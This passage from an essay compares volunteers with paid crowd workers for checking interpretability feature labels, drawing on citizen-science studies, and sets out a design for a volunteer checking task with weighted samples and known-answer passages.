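Using volunteers would save wages, but the wages for checking a sample are modest. Checking 400 labels at $2.16 each would cost $864, or about $4,300 if text takes five times as long. A project could easily spend more than that on building an interface and finding volunteers, so the savings alone are a weak reason to use them. A better reason would be that they make fewer mistakes.

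The closest evidence comes from *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* (Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2022). Participants looked at aerial photographs of the Louisiana coast and said whether each one showed a particular pattern of wetland loss or restoration, which is much like deciding whether an image fits a label. The researchers compared the majority vote for each image with the experts' answer.

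| Who answered | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Volunteers, all votes | 89.6% |
| Volunteers, with as many votes as the paid workers | 86.5% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 70.4% |
| Always answering no | 67.1% |

The paid workers did barely better than someone labeling the images without looking at them. The payment may partly explain the difference between the groups. Each worker received $1.30 for labeling as many or as few images as they liked, so careful work earned them nothing extra. Gandhi and colleagues also analyzed the data after the project had finished and did not assign people to the two groups at random.

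In a second set of photographs, experts reviewed only the images on which volunteers and workers disagreed. The experts sided with the volunteers 74.6 percent of the time, but answering "no" for every image would have matched the experts 75.9 percent of the time. The volunteers may have matched the experts more often than the workers did simply because they said "no" more often.

Other studies found smaller differences. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, gave paid workers a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search graphs of a star's brightness for the small dips that a passing planet causes. With a suitable payment scheme, the workers were about as accurate as the volunteers and possibly faster. In *Project RISE* (2020), where people looked for industrial smoke in video clips, volunteers did about as well as paid workers who had passed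 a screening. Volunteers can clearly match a screened crowd, but it would be unwise to count on the 16-point advantage from Louisiana.

Volunteers are also slower to recruit than paid workers. The Louisiana project recruited 156 paid workers in one month. Its 835 volunteers came through emails, webinars, conferences and a banner on the website of the protein-folding game Foldit, and most took part over about seven months. In a year, *Project RISE* attracted 60 volunteers whose work passed its quality check, and some contributed far more than others. Earlier research reviewed in *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation* (2020) found that volunteers were often as reliable as paid workers but more likely to leave tasks unfinished.

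Checking labels thoroughly would require a lot of work. Players of the Neuronpedia game completed about 10,000 digs. If each dig had been a page of 15 examples, that would have been enough to check about 280 labels at the rate used in *Beyond Top Activations*.

### A checking task for volunteers

Volunteers writing a label should not see existing ones. Volunteers checking a label need to see it, but not its author, score, rival labels or a model's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strongly such answers influence people. Paid crowd workers read excerpts from conversations and chose which themes from a list applied. When they worked unaided, their majority decisions included 40 percent of the themes GPT-4 had suggested for the same excerpts. When they could see the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 percent.

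The suggestions saved no time, although the workers felt more confident. The suggestions also made agreement among workers misleading. When GPT-4's choices were already highlighted, all five workers agreed on 38 percent of its suggestions, up from 8 percent without help. A site that displayed a model's answers could collect nearly unanimous votes that mostly repeated the model. It can still use those answers after people vote, as the starting probabilities in Bayes' rule.

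The examples should cover the whole activation range. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* reports that looking only at extreme activations misses valuable information about what a network represents. A page of 15 passages could contain five from different activation levels, five near misses and five random ones. The passages should appear in random order without their activations, so that the volunteer judges only whether each one fits.

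This mixture is deliberately unrepresentative, so the site would need to record each passage's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly, as in the crowd study. Without the weights, near misses would count far too much, and a good label could score poorly.

Each passage needs several independent answers. Three is a reasonable start, and passages on which people disagree need more. Gandhi and colleagues found little benefit beyond 5 to 10 volunteer votes per image.

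Fewer judgments could be enough if the volunteers have a good record. Mao and colleagues included 250 graphs with simulated planets, for which they knew the correct answers. A labeling site could likewise mix in passages that clearly fit or clearly don't, and use them to estimate each person's error rate. If a volunteer is wrong 5 percent of the time, a yes is 19 times as likely when the passage fits as when it doesn't. For a crowd worker with a 23 percent error rate, the ratio is only 3.3. If crowd workers' mistakes are unrelated, one yes from the careful volunteer is stronger evidence than two from typical crowd workers, but weaker than three.

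A game can tempt volunteers to rush even though they earn no wages. Neuronpedia rewarded each check with bones, much as Mechanical Turk usually pays for each task. The Planet Hunters experiment began with an interactive tutorial and required workers to spend at least 5 seconds on each graph to stop them from clicking through. Rewarding correct answers on the known passages would be safer than rewarding volume. A progress indicator may also help, since volunteers in Louisiana labeled roughly twice as many images when they could see how many they had done.

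Volunteers should be able to mark a label as too vague to apply. Otherwise they have to guess, and the site's operators can't tell a bad label from a careless rater. For a feature with no apparent pattern, volunteers could do the intruder test from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* instead, since it needs no label.

Volunteers could also choose subjects they know. A chess player could check labels about openings, and a nurse could check labels about drugs. A project that matched features to its volunteers' interests might find errors that a much larger group of crowd workers without this knowledge would miss.
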